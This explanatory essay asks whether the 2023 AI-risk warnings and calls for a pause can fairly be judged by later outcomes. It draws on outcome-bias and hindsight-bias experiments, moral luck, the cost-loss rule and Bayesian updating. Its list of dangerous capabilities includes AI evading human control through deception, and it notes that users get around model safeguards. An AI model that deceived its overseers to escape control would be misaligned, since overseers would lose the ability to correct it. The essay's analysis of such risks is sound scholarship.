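# Judging precautionary AI regulation by hindsight: outcome bias and self-negating warnings

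## What did the AI warnings of 2023 claim and ask for?

In 2023 AI researchers, heads of AI companies and campaigners publicly warned that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, could do harm on a very large scale. Many of them asked for a pause in development or for new laws. By December 2026 no catastrophe of the kind they described had happened, and AI had become far more capable. Some people take the growth in capability as a sign that the warnings were right, and a columnist in The Progressive wrote in April 2026 that the case against a coming catastrophe was "getting harder to make by the week". Others take more than three years without a catastrophe as a sign that the alarm was false. Judging either view requires knowing what people claimed in 2023, and the texts are less definite than either side tends to assume.

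The growth is large on most measures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates a model by its "time horizon", which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, timed on human experts, at which the model should succeed half the time. For GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in March 2023, it was about four minutes. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update puts the best models' time horizon at about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because the tasks are mostly software tasks and the set has changed over the years. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such charts overstate the models' abilities.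 Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, estimates on METR's scale are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI finds in its own internal work.

### Warnings, forecasts and precaution

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is to happen, by some date, so anyone can check it afterwards. A warning is a claim that a harm is possible, or likely enough to matter, usually with advice on what to do about it. Some warnings include a forecast, but many do not. For example, someone who shouts that the ice is thin does not say how likely it is to break, or when.

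Precautionary regulation means rules that a government adopts before anyone has shown that a suspected harm occurs. SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have been an example. One can judge such a rule ex ante, on what people could know when they made the decision, or ex post, with knowledge of what followed. A counterfactual is what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In March 2023, for example, campaigners asked companies to pause work on advanced AI. Six months later Axios, in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, reported that this work was "still charging ahead". What would have happened if the companies had paused is a counterfactual, so nobody can observe it.

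### Which systems and which harms

Most of the later argument rests on three texts from 2023. In March, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that more than 30,000 people signed. In May, the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI scientists, headed its list of signatories, followed closely by the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a long policy paper by 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, set out how a government might regulate the most capable models.

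The pause letter concerned the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which had been released about a week earlier, but did not define "more powerful". A few days later, the Future of Life Institute suggested the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy for power in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It added that it was not asking anyone to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on sale. The one-sentence statement refers only to "AI", but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) explains that the organisers meant "advanced, future AI systems".

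Anderljung and colleagues were the most careful about scope. They defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. This is narrower than the usual sense of frontier AI because the definition includes the possible danger. They also wrote that the models in use in mid-2023 did not yet appear to have such capabilities, but that regulators would be prudent to assume the next generation could. The fact that GPT-4 did not cause a disaster is therefore consistent with their assessment. None of the three texts predicts that the models then on the market would cause a catastrophe.

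The letter stated that AI with human-competitive intelligence "can pose profound risks to society and humanity". It raised specific harms only as questions about whether to let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, to automate away all the jobs, to develop minds that might one day replace us, and to risk losing control of civilisation. Such questions raise fears without committing anyone to a claim about what will happen, and the four fears would need quite different evidence. The Center for AI Safety's sentence concerns one harm, human extinction, and doesn't explain how AI would cause it. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, described "numerous pathways" to a journalist, including bioweapons, as Bova reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, but the signatories had not endorsed any of them.

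Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of dangerous capabilities:

- letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons
- producing persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, with little human instruction
- mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented, catastrophic power
- evading human control through deception

They count a model's ability as dangerous only if access to the model makes harm significantly more likely than it would otherwise be. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk.

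### Dates and probabilities

The warnings contained almost no dates or probabilities. Neither the letter nor the statement gives a year by which the harm would come or a chance that it would. The Future of Life Institute assumed, in its answers to questions, that AI matching the best humans at almost any task was possible "and sooner than many expected". That was the closest it came to a date, and in the next sentence it admitted that it might be wrong. Anderljung and colleagues came closest of all with their phrase about next-generation models, but the phrase described what could happen. They listed the danger of future models, and how soon it might arrive, among their main uncertainties, and wrote that the pace of AI development was very difficult to predict.

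The numbers in the texts concern the length of the pause and the scope of regulation, not when harm would occur. The pause was to last at least six months, and Anderljung and colleagues mention 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in training as a possible threshold above which a model might be regulated.

The extinction statement ranks AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but that ranking doesn't imply a particular probability of extinction. A risk can be a priority because it is likely, or because it would be terrible even though it is unlikely. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both have signed sincerely.

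Because the texts set no deadline, such as "by 2026", they are as hard to confirm as they are to refute. Critics may fairly object that they are hard to refute.

### What the authors asked for

The letter's requests were much more definite than its claims. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems immediately, publicly and verifiably, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, ways of marking AI-generated content, independent audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. These requests rested on the rule that powerful systems should be built only once there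 is well-justified confidence that their effects will be positive and their risks manageable. Someone can accept that rule without expecting a catastrophe, because doubt about the effects or risks is enough to rule out building a system.

The extinction statement was a call to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, and it contained no specific measures. In the press release, Hendrycks spoke of guardrails and institutions but did not name a measure either. Signing the statement was therefore compatible with opposing every bill that followed.

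Anderljung and colleagues argued for acting early on three grounds. First, particular abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, and nobody can test for all of them. Users discovered after release, for example, that telling a model to reason step by step made it markedly better at some problems. Second, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing an ability, because users keep finding ways around the safeguards. Third, models spread. Within a week of Meta giving researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, people had posted the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) on several websites. By the time a harm appears, then, the dangerous model may be impossible to recall, so that penalties and repairs after the fact come too late. All three grounds are claims about how AI development works, and one can check them without waiting for a disaster.

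They therefore proposed graded measures. Governments should start by developing safety standards and requiring developers to register and report on their work. The standards would include risk assessments before release, scrutiny by outside experts, and continued monitoring afterwards. Companies' own efforts would probably not be enough, so an authority should be able to enforce compliance. Licences, the strictest tool, would be justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They thought that requiring licences for the systems of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also warned that regulation could slow innovation, concentrate power in the licensed companies, be abused by governments, let industry capture the regulator, and fix rules too early, while the technology was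 poorly understood.

For a model whose risk assessment was inconclusive, they proposed some restrictions and close monitoring for a time, perhaps 12 months. If no clear evidence of severe risk turned up, the regulator could reclassify the model as posing no severe risk. They therefore accepted a quiet period as evidence about a particular model that people had been monitoring for that purpose, but not about the next, more capable one.

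### Why people signed the pause letter

The people who issued the warnings did not share a single forecast, though they are often discussed as if they did. For *Why They're Worried*, written for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in spring 2023, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 people, mainly the letter's earliest signatories, to ask about their views. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories.

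Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as a public statement that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Alan Winfield, who works on robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter would give companies a justification for being cautious. The signatories' fears also varied. Some worried about misinformation, others about phishing emails, people's attachment to chatbots, lost jobs or the use of AI in war. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few who worried most about threats to human existence. They agreed that development was moving too fast.

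The sample is small and self-selected, and the emails went disproportionately to people at MIT, so we can infer little from the proportions about the tens of thousands of other signatories. But even a handful of interviews is enough to show that people signed with different beliefs, and the organisers never claimed otherwise. The Future of Life Institute wrote that its staff had drafted the letter with a few outside experts, that the other signatories first saw it when asked to sign, and that not all of them agreed with it completely. Anyone who now judges the signatories right or wrong therefore has to specify which signatory and which belief. For example, Vardi's expectation that phishing emails would become more frequent and more convincing could come true even if Koppel's fear never does.

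### An early argument from failed prophecies

Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, answered the letter in the July 2023 issue with *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (Bailey, 2023), which cited earlier predictions of disaster that had failed. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. In 1970 S. Dillon Ripley of the Smithsonian Institution expected 75 percent of animal species to be extinct before 2000, and in 2002 the geologist Colin Campbell forecast that oil production would peak around 2022, followed by war and starvation. Bailey concluded that such failures were a reason to be skeptical of fears about AI.

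The strength of this argument is that it is ex ante, using only what anyone could know in 2023. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. Bailey picked four prophecies because they had failed, and to learn how often alarms prove false, one would also have to count the alarms that harm did follow. That count could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, since nobody would be left to record it. The older predictions also differ in kind from the texts of 2023, because all four included a date and Russell's also included odds. Bailey could show that the pause letter resembled these failed predictions, but not that it had failed in the same way.

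Bailey also objects, independently of the track record, that requiring confidence in a system's good effects before building it would take nearly perfect foresight, which people lack. Bailey argues that new technologies become safe through trial and error, and that OpenAI was right to release weaker systems and learn from them. Benjamin Rosman, one of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, granted that software normally improves this way, but feared that with AI there might be a branch of the future "where you only have one shot at getting something right". The disagreement is over whether the first serious error would be small enough to learn from.

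## Does a good or bad outcome show that a decision was good or bad?

A sensible decision can turn out badly, and someone who drives home drunk has taken a foolish risk even if they arrive safely. Yet both sides of the dispute over the 2023 warnings judge the advice by what has happened since. Psychologists have studied this habit since the 1970s, mostly with stories about surgery, gambles and floods, and they distinguish two errors. Outcome bias means rating a decision by its result when the result adds nothing relevant to what the decision maker knew. Hindsight bias means overestimating how probable an outcome looked beforehand, after learning that it happened.

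### The same decision with different results

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports the classic experiments on this bias. In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one story, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students read two versions of this story, placed well apart in the questionnaire. The operation succeeded in one and killed the man in the other. The instructions told the students to rate the thinking behind the decision. Their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician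 had the same information in both versions.

Across the seven pairs of stories that differed only in the result, students rated the successful version 0.70 points higher on average. They rated the success higher in 44% of these comparisons, the failure higher in 9%, and the two equally in 46%. Many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the design probably understated the effect. The gap was widest, at more than a full point, in a story about a physician choosing between two diagnostic tests that were equally good on the figures given. It disappeared in a story about a worthless test for a foot infection.

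Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Those seven had still rated successes higher, as had four students who believed they had ignored the outcome. Because eight is a very small sample, Baron and Hershey asked 29 students in a later experiment and excluded the ratings of anyone who thought outcomes should count. The bias was smaller but still present, at 2.9 points on a scale from −30 to 30. It also affected predictions of the physician's future competence, even though the instructions explained that other people performed the operations.

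One of the stories resembles the choice between precaution and waiting. A woman has a 5% chance of having a cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it at once only if the chance is at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also give a false alarm for 20% of healthy patients. Of 1,000 such women, 50 would have the cancer and 40 of them would test positive, as would 190 of the 950 healthy women. A positive result would therefore mean a 40 in 230 chance of cancer, or about 17%, which is still too low for immediate treatment. The right decision is to skip the X-ray, because it has costs and dangers and cannot change what the physician should do.

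On a scale from −30 to 30, 41 students rated physicians who skipped or ordered a useless X-ray for a woman. They gave a physician who skipped it −1.0 if the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer. A physician who ordered it got 16.8 and 11.2 respectively. When a group of 29 rated the same stories, the outcome hardly affected the rating for skipping the X-ray (−10.5 against −11.0), but the preference for ordering it was just as strong. It seems that people approve of some precautions whether or not they could have helped.

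The result of the rejected option also affected ratings. In another experiment, 40 students judged simple gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, so there was no hidden information to guess at. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and he would learn what the gamble would have paid even if he turned it down. Students rated the choice to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200, they rated that choice 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300, although he received $200 either way. Across all the gambles, the result of the rejected option moved ratings by about 5 points, and the actual result moved them by about 10.

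People judging an AI policy decision have to imagine what the rejected option would have led to. Someone who imagines that a pause in 2023 would have averted a disaster will judge the decision not to pause differently from someone who imagines that it would have delayed medical discoveries.

Baron and Hershey suggest several causes for the bias. Judging by results is generally a good rule, and people may apply it to cases where it does not hold. A death on the operating table also draws attention to the argument against operating. The researchers found some evidence for this second cause, but it could explain only part of the effect. People may also treat luck as a lasting trait. In the last experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing which of two decks to draw a card from, and that a red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery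 deck" whose mix of colors was unknown. In one version, the classmate tries the mystery deck, loses, switches to the ordinary deck and loses again. In another, the classmate wins with the mystery deck, switches anyway and wins again. Switching makes more sense after a loss, because a black card suggests that the mystery deck has few red ones. Yet after the two losses, 12 students became less willing to let the classmate choose for them again, and only 3 became more willing. After the two wins, 1 became less willing and 13 became more willing.

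### How well the effect holds up

The original experiment had only 20 students, so the size of the effect was very uncertain. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-surgery story with 692 people recruited online, having registered their predictions and methods in advance. Each participant read only one version, so nobody could compare the two endings or repeat an earlier answer. When the physician made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if the patient died. When the patient made it, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. The gaps were 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers spread), which is large for a psychology experiment. However, the study used only one story. It also had no version without an ending, so it cannot show whether success raised the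 ratings or death lowered them.

The participants' principles were quite different from those of the Pennsylvania students. When asked whether the outcome should count, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), they gave an average answer above 4, and only 44 people chose 1 or 2. Those 44 still showed a bias of 0.64 standard deviations. Because the question came after the rating, some people may have been defending the rating they had just given. But many people seem to think it is proper to judge decisions by their results, and if so, reminding them of their own principles will not stop them.

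It is less clear that outcome bias extends to judgements of ethics. In 2010 Francesca Gino, Lisa Shu and Max Bazerman reported that chance results influenced people's judgements of how ethical a decision was, especially when the victim was an identified person. Li, Moore and colleagues (2025) repeated one of the paper's five studies in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, and their main preregistered analysis did not confirm the result. Bazerman, who took part in the replication, no longer stands by the 2010 paper and reported that he never had its raw data, according to Many Co-Authors, a website on which Gino's co-authors describe the sources of the data in their joint papers. The failed replication may therefore be evidence against that paper more than against outcome bias in ethical judgement generally, and it does not affect the results on surgery and gambles.

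### Before and after a flood

In the experiments on outcome bias, the students knew the odds. In most real disputes, people have to estimate how likely a harm looked before it happened. Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist, showed in 1975 that they tend to estimate too high. As Baron and Hershey describe the study, Fischhoff told people how a story had ended and asked what probability others who did not know the ending would give it. Their answers were higher than the probabilities the others actually gave. This bias can add to outcome bias. Learning of a harm makes it seem more foreseeable, which makes the decision look worse, and it also directly lowers people's rating of the decision.

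Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects judgements of a precaution. Seventy-six Stanford students listened to a half-hour recording about a new drawbridge in the city of Duluth. In winter, ice or debris could get stuck under the bridge and flood the riverbank, unless the city paid an operator to stand by and raise it. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost about $1 million. American courts often decide negligence by a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which someone should take a precaution if

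B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Here that meant hiring the operator if the chance of a flood in any year was above 10%. The evidence left room for doubt. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boat break loose in winter in ten years, while a retired inspector recalled four or five cases in 40.

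One group heard this evidence as if at a planning meeting, before any flood, and 6 of its 25 members (24%) voted to hire the operator. A second group heard it as if at a trial, after the city had decided against hiring an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery, and 15 of 26 (58%) held the city liable. A third group heard the same trial, but the judge warned them about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone. In that group, 14 of 25 (56%) still held the city liable. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from the warning.

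A planning meeting differs from a trial, and some jurors may have decided on liability first and then picked a probability above or below 10% to match. The experiment also doesn't show which group was closer to the true risk. Kamin and Rachlinski mention a possible "foresight bias", in which people underrate a disaster because it has not happened yet. If this bias exists, people who dismissed the AI warnings in 2023 may have been biased even though they did not know the future.

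Unlike the Duluth study, in which no participant was told of a winter without a flood, Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* included a harmless outcome. In the first of its ten experiments, 169 participants read about Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer who houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years ago. She has paid for flood protection in the past, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In one version, the river stays low. In the other, an unexpected downpour floods the lodgings and kills a worker and two children. Participants who read about the deaths thought that a flood had been more likely and that Ms Russel had had less reason to expect a dry year. They also judged her more negligent, more blameworthy and more deserving of punishment.

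Kneer and Skoczeń then tried to reduce the bias. Asking people to estimate the probability before they learned the outcome helped somewhat, as did asking them to imagine other outcomes. Having an expert state how probable the harm had been beforehand worked best, but this requires a figure that people accept. The AI warnings of 2023 gave almost no probabilities, so there is no agreed figure for correcting judgments made in hindsight.

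### When an outcome is evidence

An outcome can still be evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey sort information about the odds by who has it. Actor information is what only the decision maker knew at the time, judge information is what only the person judging knows afterwards, and joint information is what both know. The outcome is judge information. In the experiments, the students knew everything that the decision maker knew, so the outcome could not reveal any actor information. Outside the laboratory, decision makers often know much that the people judging them don't. If a space shuttle explodes and outsiders know little else, they have good reason to suspect that somebody decided badly and to hold an inquiry.

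*Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, explains how strong such evidence is. A bad outcome counts against a decision to the extent that bad decisions lead to it more often than good ones do. In the form of Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

odds that the decision was bad, given the harm = odds beforehand × (chance of the harm after a bad decision ÷ chance of the harm after a good one)

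Suppose, with invented figures, that careless decisions lead to harm 20% of the time and careful ones 5% of the time. An outsider initially thinks a given decision is equally likely to have been careless or careful. If harm follows, the probability that it was careless rises from 50% to 80%. If no harm follows, the probability falls only to about 46%, because most careless decisions also end without harm. For rare harms, a disaster is therefore much stronger evidence against a decision than the absence of a disaster is in its favour. A judge who already knows everything the decision maker knew learns nothing more from the outcome about how good the decision was.

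Courts disagree about how to apply this. *Hindsight Evidence* discusses *Sherrod v. Berry*, a case in which a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat, and a search found no weapon. The majority of the appeals court held that the jury should not hear that the driver was unarmed, because the officer could not have known it. Dissenting judges thought the fact could help the jury decide what kind of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer. They treated the outcome as evidence of actor information, because the dispute was partly about what the officer had seen.

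AI companies also have actor information, such as the results of internal tests. If a model caused serious harm, outsiders would have reason to suspect that its developer had seen signs of danger, and to demand the records. They would learn much less from later events about an outside academic who signed the pause letter on the basis of published research, because anyone can read that research and judge whether it supported the academic's view. The chief executives who signed the extinction statement are in between, since part of what they knew was private.

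Outcomes can also improve estimates for later decisions. Baron and Hershey give the example of a deck of cards. Someone who does not know how many cards are red learns a little from each draw, while someone who knows that the deck is ordinary and puts every card back learns nothing. This learning needs a series of similar decisions. It is debatable how similar decisions about AI are, because each new generation of models may be more like a new deck. How much a run of years without a disaster should reassure anyone depends on how likely that run would have been if the danger were real.

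People can also overlook evidence about risk because an event ended well. A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but did not. For example, debris might strike a spacecraft and miss the fuel tank by luck. A manager who looks only at the mission's success will launch the next spacecraft unchanged, although the strike showed that debris can hit the craft. A near miss is evidence that a safeguard works if the safeguard prevented the disaster, but if luck prevented it, the near miss is a reason to think the system is more dangerous than it looked.

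### Accountability and moral luck

If people are not allowed to judge decisions by their results, decision makers could escape responsibility. After any disaster, a minister or chief executive could say that the odds had looked good at the time, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise. Baron and Hershey accept much of this. They consider outcomes especially useful evidence when decision makers have a motive to deceive the people who evaluate them. They also think it generally makes sense to punish people more for worse consequences. It is hard to find out what someone knew, so severity is a clue to negligence, and a simple rule may set a clearer precedent for others.

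A deeper argument is that results properly affect blame even when everyone knows all the facts. Kneer and Skoczeń illustrate it with two careful, well-rested drivers, Frank and Su, who keep to the speed limit. A child jumps in front of Frank's car and dies, while Su reaches the office without incident. Many people would blame Frank more, yet it also seems unjust to blame anyone for what was outside their control. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck, after work by Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel in the 1970s. Williams said that a driver who kills a child through no fault of their own feels, and ought to feel, a kind of regret that a bystander does not. Nagel argued that luck affects so much of what people do that if we never blamed them for what luck affects, we could blame them for hardly anything. Neither concluded that driving like Frank's is bad.

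The experiments weaken the argument for blame, though less so for punishment. Kneer and Skoczeń report that, in *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery found that the vast majority of people who compared a lucky and an unlucky agent side by side judged them the same. People judge the two differently mainly when each person reads about only one of them, which is also how people encounter real events. In the story of Ms Russel, the deaths affected blame almost entirely by changing people's beliefs about how probable the flood had seemed and how negligent she had been. Those beliefs accounted for only about a third of the effect on punishment, so people seem to have punished partly for the harm itself. Nobes and Panagiotaki found that people usually assign severe punishment for an accident only if the person was negligent and the outcome was bad. They also discuss whether hindsight bias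 or a more rational updating of moral judgements better explains the influence of outcomes.

Much of the disagreement goes away if one asks separately whether the decision was good, who is responsible for the harm, and what to learn from it. Whether Ms Russel decided well depends on the river's record, the cost of protection, and what else she knew or could have found out. The deaths matter to that question only if they reveal something about those facts. Whether she should compensate the families is a question of responsibility, and a society may reasonably make people pay for harm they cause without calling every such decision foolish. The pause letter's request for liability for harm caused by AI fits this view. When Ms Russel decides what to do next year, she should take the flood fully into account.

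Keeping these questions apart is hard because a court or a parliament often has to settle all of them at once. But mixing them up can encourage excessive precautions. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that if juries judge precautions in hindsight, people who fear lawsuits will spend more on safety than the risk justifies. A regulator who expects blame for any harm, but little blame for an unnecessary rule, has a similar incentive to overregulate.

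### Regulate or wait, harm or no harm

A government that hears a warning can adopt precautionary rules or wait, and serious harm may or may not follow. It is unclear which of these four cases describes AI since 2023. The companies did not pause, but governments have adopted some rules. There has been no catastrophe, but signatories who worried about lesser harms, such as phishing, may count those. In each case, people may be tempted to draw a conclusion that the outcome alone does not support.

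| | Serious harm follows | No serious harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| **The government regulates** | *"The rule was useless."* The harm might have been worse, or come sooner, without the rule. A rule can be worth its cost even if it only makes harm less likely. | *"The rule saved us"*, or *"There was never any danger."* The rule may have worked, the danger may never have existed, or a real danger may have come to nothing by luck. |
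| **The government waits** | *"Waiting was negligent."* The harm may have looked too unlikely at the time to justify the cost of a rule. | *"Waiting was wise and the warning was a false alarm."* Most risks that are worth guarding against do no harm in most years, so a reckless decision to wait will often turn out well. |

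## How often should a justified warning come to nothing?

Even excellent forecasters will sometimes warn of harms that don't happen. How many such warnings people should accept depends on how burdensome a precaution is and how bad the harm would be. Meteorologists have a simple rule for this, and similar arithmetic shows how much a few years without a catastrophe should change anyone's mind about AI.

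### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that a precaution costs C and completely prevents a loss L. People who take it pay C whether or not the danger was real. People who do without it pay nothing if no harm comes and L if it does, so if the probability of harm is p, they lose p × L on average. The precaution is worth taking when that average loss is greater than the cost:

p × L > C, or p > C/L

This is Learned Hand's negligence formula, rearranged to give the lowest probability at which someone should act.

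Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied the rule to Aesop's fable about a shepherd boy who raises false alarms. Answering a shout costs $60 if six villagers each give up an hour's work at $10 an hour, and the loss is $600 if a wolf takes three sheep worth $200 each. C/L is 10%, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf, and as many as 90% of his shouts could be false alarms. The villagers stopped coming after two or three, and Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been "to overestimate the rationality of the villagers".

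In a 2026 post in the newsletter worldspiritsockpuppet, the AI researcher Katja Grace used the same reasoning to defend people who warn about AI. If losing the flock is 100 times as bad as answering an alarm, the villagers should accept up to 99 false alarms for every real one. At that point, answering all 100 alarms is exactly as bad as losing the flock. Grace points out that the boy in the original fable was lying, whereas people now say "crying wolf" of anyone whose warning wasn't followed by disaster. Several people had asked Grace whether AI safety advocates cried wolf about some earlier GPT model. Grace knew of nobody who had, but later regretted rushing to say so, because the denial implied that even one unfulfilled warning would be shameful. Grace fears that people who see real risks will keep quiet to protect their movement's credibility.

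The figure of 99 is an upper limit. Someone who warns at any probability above 1% will also warn when the probability is 30% or 80%, and many of those warnings will come true. Roulston and Smith consider a case where every probability from 0 to 100% is equally common. If a forecaster warned at anything above 10%, 45% of the warnings would be false alarms, half the maximum of 90%. When disasters are rare, high probabilities are rare too, so the share of false alarms will be closer to the limit.

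The rule also takes the warner's probability as given, so a boy who sincerely believes there is a 10% chance of a wolf should shout, however poor his reasons. One might therefore expect nine false alarms in a row from a good lookout, but also from a nervous one who overestimates the danger. Grace accepts that society should not "let the alarmist off the hook" for any number of alarms, and proposes recording and scoring people's forecasts.

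### Who pays, and how well the precaution works

One reader replied to Grace that the shepherd and the neighbours may weigh an alarm differently. Suppose the shepherd considers answering an alarm a hundredth as bad as the loss it could prevent, but the neighbours consider it a tenth as bad, perhaps because few of the sheep are theirs. If one alarm in 20 is real, the shepherd is right to keep shouting and the neighbours are right to stay at home, so nobody will come even when there is a wolf.

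This is a serious objection for AI. Most of the academics who signed the pause letter would have lost little from a pause. AI companies and their investors would have lost more, as would people waiting for something AI might deliver sooner. A catastrophe would hurt all of them, but they may disagree about, for example, how much weight to give later generations. Someone with a fatal illness who hopes for a drug designed with AI can reasonably demand a higher probability of catastrophe before accepting a delay than a healthy signatory would. The cost-loss rule gives each of them a threshold, but it does not settle whose threshold a government should use.

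The simple rule also assumes that the precaution always works. If it prevents only a fraction e of the expected loss, the condition becomes

p > C/(e × L)

and the threshold rises as the precaution gets weaker or more expensive.

| Cost of the precaution, as a share of the loss | Share of the expected loss it prevents | Lowest probability that justifies it | Most false alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
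| 1% | all | 1% | 99 |
| 1% | half | 2% | 49 |
| 1% | a tenth | 10% | 9 |
| 10% | all | 10% | 9 |
| 10% | half | 20% | 4 |

If a six-month pause cost 1% as much as a catastrophe and reduced the expected loss from that catastrophe by only 1%, it would not be worth its cost unless the catastrophe were otherwise certain. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about a pause, or about licences for developers, because they expect the measure to achieve different things.

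The rule is hard to apply to human extinction. If L is enormous, C/L is close to zero, and almost any measure with some chance of helping seems justified. This resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it sensible to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. A reader of Grace's newsletter thinks people usually make the opposite mistake, a "reversal of Pascal's Wager" in which they refuse to work against a catastrophe until they are almost certain it will come. Both mistakes are possible. When the loss is vast, whether a precaution is justified depends on very small values of p and e, which nobody can measure well, and on whether the precaution might itself do great harm, for example by giving governments power they could abuse.

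The kind of danger a warning describes also matters. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* is a short online story about a boy who shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers find no wolf, decide that he is an alarmist and stay in bed on the third day, when the wolf comes. One reader commented that the boy could mean that there is a 5% chance of a wolf coming on any evening, or he could be raising the alarm each time he thinks there is a 5% chance that one is in the village now. Running out of the house makes sense only in the second case. If wolves are a constant danger, the villagers would do better to build a fence, and they should compare its cost with the danger over all the years it will last. Even a 0.1% chance of disaster each year adds up to about 3% over 30 years.

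The AI warnings of 2023 were mostly about a continuing danger. The pause letter did ask laboratories to stop at once, but it also called for regulators, audits and safety research, which are more like long-term safeguards. It is therefore a mistake to count every year since 2023 as a separate false alarm.

### What quiet years should change

Still, years without a catastrophe are evidence. To see how strong it is, take two views of AI. On the first, there is a 5% chance of catastrophe every year, and on the second, the chance is 0.1%. Suppose that someone in 2023 could not choose between them and gave each a credence (a degree of belief) of 50%. Three years then pass without a catastrophe. The first view gave this result a probability of 0.95³, or 0.857, and the second gave it 0.999³, or 0.997. By Bayes's rule, the credence in the first view becomes

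(0.5 × 0.857) ÷ (0.5 × 0.857 + 0.5 × 0.997) = 0.46

After three quiet years, the probability that the more alarming view is right has fallen from 50% to 46%. The fall is small because even people who held that view should have put the odds of three quiet years at about six to one.

| Quiet years | Credence in the 5% view | Chance of catastrophe in the next year, averaged over both views |
|---|---|---|
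| 0 | 50% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 46% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 38% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 27% | 1.4% |
| 30 | 18% | 1.0% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.3% |

The probability of the first view falls to 5% only after 59 quiet years. The last column matters more for policy because it can be compared with C/L. If a precaution costs a hundredth of the loss each year and prevents the whole loss, someone who was undecided in 2023 should keep paying for it until about 30 quiet years have passed, even though by then they would be fairly sure that the 0.1% view was right.

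Someone who gave the 5% view only a 10% credence in 2023 should have lowered that credence to about 9%. On these figures, three quiet years are far too few to make a worried person and a relaxed one agree.

A dated warning with a high probability is much easier to test. Suppose that the first view had instead put the chance of a catastrophe within three years at 90%. It would have given three quiet years a probability of only 0.1, and the credence in it would fall from 50% to

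0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.997) = 0.09

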